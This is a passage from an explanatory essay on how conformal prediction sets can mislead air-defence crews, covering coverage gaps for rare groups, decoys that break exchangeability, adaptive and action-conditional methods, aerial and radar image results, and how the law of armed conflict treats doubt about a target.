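The sets can reach the promised 99% coverage and still omit the true class for every track in a small group. Suppose that friendly aircraft with failed transponders, like the Tornado shot down over Kuwait, make up 1% of tracks, or 100 in every 10,000. If the sets omit "friendly" for all 100 but contain the true class for the other 9,900, coverage is still 99%.

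Friendly aircraft with failed transponders also change what the two-name set means. In the case where 86% of tracks with the set were hostile, the set appeared for 400 hostile aircraft, 60 airliners and 3 friendly aircraft. If all 100 friendly aircraft with failed transponders received it, the hostile share would fall to 71%. The expected loss would then be 286 for engaging and 143 for holding, so the better action would switch from engaging to holding, but the figure on the screen would stay the same.

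Calibrating this group separately would fix the coverage, but a finite 99% threshold requires at least 99 examples from the group. With fewer, the method would have to include "friendly" every time. If the group makes up 1% of traffic, an engineer would have to identify about 9,900 tracks to collect 99 examples.

Even 99 examples are a bare minimum, because the threshold is then the highest of their scores. A single odd example can set it, and about one such calibration set in seven would give the group a long-run coverage below 98%. An air force could collect examples faster by flying exercises with transponders switched off, but undamaged aircraft on a planned exercise may not look like damaged ones returning home. The looser threshold would have to apply to every track with no transponder reply, so many hostile aircraft would also have "friendly" in their sets.

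The crew can also concentrate the errors by choosing which tracks to focus on. *Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) deals with analysts who report only the sets they consider informative, such as those that exclude a particular class. Coverage among the selected cases can be much lower than the stated rate. An air-defence crew makes a similar selection when it focuses on tracks whose sets exclude every civilian and friendly identity. Suppose the sets for 100 of 10,000 tracks miss the true identity, and 60 of those misses are among the 150 tracks labelled {hostile}. Coverage is then 99% overall but 60% among the {hostile} tracks, which are the ones the crew is most likely to fire on.

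*Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee* (2026) addresses this by requiring the guarantee to hold separately within the cases where each action is taken. A system that recommends 990 holds and 10 engagements could be right 99% of the time even if all 10 engagements were wrong. Such a system would fail the stricter requirement. However, the rarer an action is, the longer it takes to collect enough cases to calibrate it.

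### Decoys, new types and late answers

The guarantee also requires the calibration cases and the approaching aircraft to be exchangeable, and an opponent has every reason to violate that assumption. A cheap drone may carry reflectors that make it look like a strike aircraft on radar, and a strike aircraft may fly an airliner's route at an airliner's speed. If the opponent knows that the crew holds fire whenever the set contains "airliner", the disguise only has to keep that label in the set, which is easier than making it the classifier's first choice.

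In image tests reported in *Probabilistically robust conformal prediction* (2023), ordinary prediction sets with a 90% target included the true class less than 80% of the time on all three datasets when an attacker altered the images. One robust method stayed above 95%, but with much larger sets. The paper's own method stayed within two percentage points of the target with smaller sets than that robust method. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, study a defence that also alters the calibration cases, and analyse how the strength of those alterations affects coverage under attack. The defender therefore has to anticipate the attack. Small changes to a digital image also differ from a physical decoy, which changes what every sensor receives.

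A new aircraft type breaks the assumption in another way. A new model of strike aircraft, for example, may have scores unlike any in the calibration set, even if strike aircraft is a class on the classifier's list.

Weighted conformal methods correct for known changes. Suppose haze affected 10% of the calibration cases but affects 50% of today's tracks. When setting the threshold, the engineer gives each hazy case a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each clear case a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. This works if the engineer knows the new proportions and if an aircraft that looks a certain way in haze is as likely to be an airliner as before. Decoys violate the second condition, and reweighting can't account for a new aircraft type because no calibration case resembles it.

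Adaptive methods make no such assumption and adjust the error rate after each outcome instead. A simple version is

new α = current α + γ × (target α − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set lacked the true class and 0 if it did not, and γ sets the size of the steps. With a 1% target and γ = 0.005, one miss cuts the working error rate from 1% to about 0.5%, which lengthens the sets, and it takes 99 hits to bring it back. In the long run the miss rate settles near the target even if an opponent keeps changing tactics.

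But the method can update only after the crew learns whether a set contained the true identity, which may take hours or never happen. Updates then come mostly from the aircraft that were easiest to identify. Being right on average over the long run also helps little in the first raid that uses a new decoy, because the threshold moves only after the misses.

### Coverage on aerial and radar images

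Measured results on real sensor images are encouraging when the conditions stay the same. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* used drone pictures of seven kinds of event, including floods, fires and traffic collisions. There were only 386 training pictures, 261 for calibration and 112 for testing, and the experiment repeated the whole process on 50 random splits. These are the results for the smallest network with a 90% target:

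| Method | Average coverage (± standard deviation) | Average set size |
|---|---|---|
| Simple score | 91% ± 3 | 1.75 |
| APS | 95% ± 2 | 2.48 |
| RAPS | 95% ± 2 | 2.59 |

Sets of fewer than two names out of seven are short enough to use. Coverage with the simple score fell to 83% in one of the 50 splits, but samples of this size would vary about that much by chance. RAPS gave much shorter sets than APS on ImageNet's 1,000 classes but slightly longer ones here, probably because a list of seven has no long tail to cut off. All the pictures came from one collection and the splits were random, so the experiment satisfied exchangeability by design.

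The UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory has tried related methods on surveillance images. In *The Uncertain Object*, Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) applied conformal risk control to a network that has to find objects in satellite images, and in drone pictures of floating objects, before anyone can identify them. Conformal risk control limits the average of a chosen loss instead of the rate at which sets miss the true class. They chose as their loss the share of real objects that the network failed to report, since intelligence staff generally regard a missed object as the most serious error.

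Copley and colleagues allowed the networks to miss 10% to 30% of objects in the drone pictures and 30% to 50% in the satellite images, so the limits they tried were far from 99%. Both networks gave some real objects scores close to zero, and catching those would mean accepting very many false detections, which frustrates analysts. They still find the approach simple and effective for choosing a network's settings and showing its uncertainty. For an air-defence crew, a 99% set describes only the tracks that the system has found.

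In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) address a problem closer to the crew's. They build prediction sets for automatic target recognition in synthetic aperture radar, which forms images from radar echoes. Their classifiers had to handle targets of unknown types, with only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. Both difficulties are normal in military work, where labelled examples of an opponent's newest equipment are scarce.

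### Testing the action instead of the set

Coverage doesn't measure how often the crew would take a disastrous action. In the two-name example, if the aircraft is an airliner, the set is correct, but a crew that follows the 0.95 still shoots it down. *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, the 2026 medical paper on severe treatment errors, makes the same point about melanoma, where a set can contain the right diagnosis while the patient is sent to routine follow-up. Its method therefore measures how often severe cases receive a harmful action. The air-defence equivalent would be the share of airliners and friendly aircraft that a crew following the system would engage.

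The method starts from Wang and Dobriban's rule and adds a penalty for harmful actions on cases that are probably severe. On chest X-rays, this cut the rate of severe errors from 4.68% to 0.54%, but raised the average modelled loss across all decisions from 0.39 to 1.18.

Showing that an error rate is low takes more cases than setting a threshold does. If an engineer sees no errors at all, the smallest number of severe cases that can support a limit δ is

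n = ⌈ln η / ln(1 − δ)⌉,

where η is the accepted chance of wrongly certifying that one claim. With δ = 1% and η = 5%, this gives the 299 cases mentioned earlier, three times as many as a finite threshold needs. The chest X-ray study tested many policies and several claims together, which made η much smaller and raised n to 1,233. It had 366 severe cases. Shortlisting a single policy beforehand would have lowered the requirement to 459, still more than it had.

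Error rates are hardest to bound for rare groups. The skin-lesion data included only 42 cases of squamous cell carcinoma. The chosen policy made no severe errors on them, but at the confidence level the study required, the true error rate could still have been as high as 21.6%. If this had been the only claim tested, the upper limit would have been 6.9%. An air force with only 42 recorded tracks of friendly aircraft with failed transponders would face the same uncertainty.

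The study also added the option of referring the patient to a specialist, which counted as harmless. Average loss fell from 1.08 to between 0.28 and 0.40, depending on the penalty set for a referral. At the lowest penalty, the system referred every patient. A targeting aid with too low a penalty for delay would likewise recommend another check for every track.

### What the law requires in case of doubt

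Article 52(3) of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions applies to some of this doubt. If there is doubt whether an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house or school, is making an effective contribution to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. An airliner is normally a civilian object, so the presumption would protect one that a crew had recognised as an airliner but suspected of carrying troops.

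It applies less directly to the example, because the crew doubts what the aircraft is, not how it is being used. Two other provisions help cover this case. Article 50(1) requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, which matters for anyone on board. Article 57(2) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare (2009), a non-binding statement of the law by experts, lists evidence that can help verify an aircraft's status, including radio replies, radar signatures, identification codes and flight path.

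None of these rules gives a probability. When the United Kingdom ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption about persons applies only if substantial doubt remains after assessing the available information, and does not override a commander's duty to protect their troops. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, asked whether it was reasonable to believe, given the information the attacker had, that the target was military. The United States is not a party to the protocol, and its Defense Department rejected a general presumption of civilian status in its law of war manual for years before adopting a version of one in 2023.

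Whether a name appears in a prediction set can't serve as the legal test of doubt. In the example, "airliner" stays in the set whether its probability is 0.05 or 0.95. If its presence alone made an attack unlawful, a designer could make the attack lawful by lowering the coverage target from 99% to 90%, which might remove the name without any new evidence about the aircraft. The name's absence is also weak evidence that the aircraft isn't an airliner, because a method with 99% coverage overall can still make many errors in one group.

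The name "airliner" on the screen is relevant to the duty to verify. A crew that saw it and had time for a radio call would struggle to argue afterwards that the call was not feasible or that there was no reason to make one. With 20 seconds left, the crew's argument would be stronger, and a court would have to consider what else the crew knew.
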